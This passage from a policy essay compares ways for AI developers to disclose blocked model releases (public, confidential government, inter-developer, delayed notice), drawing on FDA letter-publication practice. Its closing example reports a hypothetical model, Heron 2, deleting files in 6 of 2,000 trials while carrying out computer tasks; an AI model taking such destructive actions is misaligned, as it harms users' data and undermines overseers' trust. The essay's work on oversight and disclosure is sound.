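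The rule allows most notices of a block, because it doesn't cover messages to a regulator or to anyone who has expressly agreed to keep the information confidential. A developer could therefore tell the EU's AI Office about a block without telling investors. It could also tell other developers if they sign a confidentiality agreement. Notifying cloud distributors requires more care, because some are also shareholders. Amazon, for instance, sells access to Anthropic's models and has invested in the company. An automatic message about a material block should go to such a distributor only under a confidentiality agreement, and the people who read it must not trade on it.

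Drug companies' behavior suggests that the stock market encourages disclosure, but not enough. In the study of refuse-to-file letters, companies listed in the US disclosed only 14 of the 42 they received. Private companies disclosed 1 of 35, and the company that disclosed it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The difference between listed and private companies may have other causes.

Companies become more careful when somebody else may publish the facts. The FDA's policy raises the risk of lawsuits because shareholders can compare what a company said with the agency's letter, according to Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026). A decision record could also make developers more careful. If a developer knows that an auditor or a court may read record 41, it has good reason not to claim that it delayed the release to polish the model.

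### Four ways to give notice

A developer could immediately announce each blocked release to the public, tell a government in confidence, tell other developers about the hazard, or publish information about the blocks later, perhaps only as totals.

| Policy | Who can act on it | Main drawbacks | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate public notice | Everyone, including customers and investors | Attackers and rivals read it too; the high cost of each notice discourages testing | People already use a model with the same flaw |
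| Confidential notice to government | Officials, who can ask for evidence and warn agencies | Officials may overreact, leak the news or want the capability for themselves | Hazards involving weapons, hacking or loss of control |
| Sharing among developers | Teams about to train or release similar models | Rivals benefit; the public can't check what they share | Technical flaws that are likely to recur |
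| Delayed or aggregate publication | Researchers, legislators and the public | The news arrives too late to prevent much harm | Judging whether release gates work |

Immediate public notice is the easiest to verify, since everybody can see whether the developer gave it. But it also harms the developer most each time a release is blocked, and in the example above that harm stopped the developer from testing. It is best kept for cases where people need to act. If the test that blocked a new build shows that the current version can also delete files, the developer should tell current users the same day.

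Confidential notice to a government harms the developer less than public notice and reaches people who can demand evidence, but its value depends on who receives it. An agency that hacks foreign computers may be more interested in a model's hacking skills than in its safety, so the notice should go to a body with no such role. Confidentiality also has to be reliable. Eva Temkin, a lawyer who opposes the FDA's policy of publishing rejection letters, argues that it hinders discussion between companies and the agency, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Expert*. Steven Grossman, a consultant, told BioSpace that both sides would write differently and get used to it. Even if he is right, a developer that expects its notice to leak will put less in it.

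Sharing among developers is the fastest way to get a warning to the people who can fix the problem, and four of the largest developers already have an agreement that could cover it. But sharing carries a legal risk that notifying a government doesn't, because competition authorities are suspicious of rivals who tell one another when they plan to launch products. Developers can reduce this risk by describing the hazard and the test without giving the launch date, and by sending everything through a neutral body. The warning also doesn't reach companies outside the group, and a small developer among them may be the one that most needs it.

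Delaying publication avoids most of the harm to the developer, but the delay has to be short. When the FDA published refuse-to-file letters after it had approved a drug, it did so a median of 34 months after sending them. With one major AI release every 110 days, a notice delayed that long would appear about nine releases after the block. Six months seems a more useful limit. Publishing only the total number of blocks conceals whose release was blocked if there are enough of them. If three companies report one block between them in a year, readers will guess which company it was.

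The European Medicines Agency offers a model for what to publish. When a company's application for a medicine fails, the agency usually publishes a readable report or a set of questions and answers, whereas the FDA publishes a redacted letter. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes proposals to bring the FDA closer to the European approach, with a fixed deadline and short neutral summaries. Companies would have to justify each redaction they want, and the FDA would decide. Mistakes are likely without such a process. In 2025 the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* that it knew of no company that had been asked to check the FDA's redactions.

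These policies work better together than alone. A sensible default would be for developers of frontier models to tell one government body, in confidence, about every submission to a release gate, including the outcome and the list of tests. They would also warn other developers, including those outside the existing group, about any hazard that is likely to recur. They would publish a short summary six months after a block, or when a repaired version is released, if that is sooner. A developer could ask for more time if describing the hazard would still be dangerous, but the government body would decide.

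For Heron 2, the government would have heard about the block within a few days of March 9. Other developers would have learned how the test worked and that a model with permission to carry out computer tasks had deleted files in 6 of 2,000 trials. The public summary would have come out on April 7 with the release of build 4, when customers were deciding whether to trust the model with their files.
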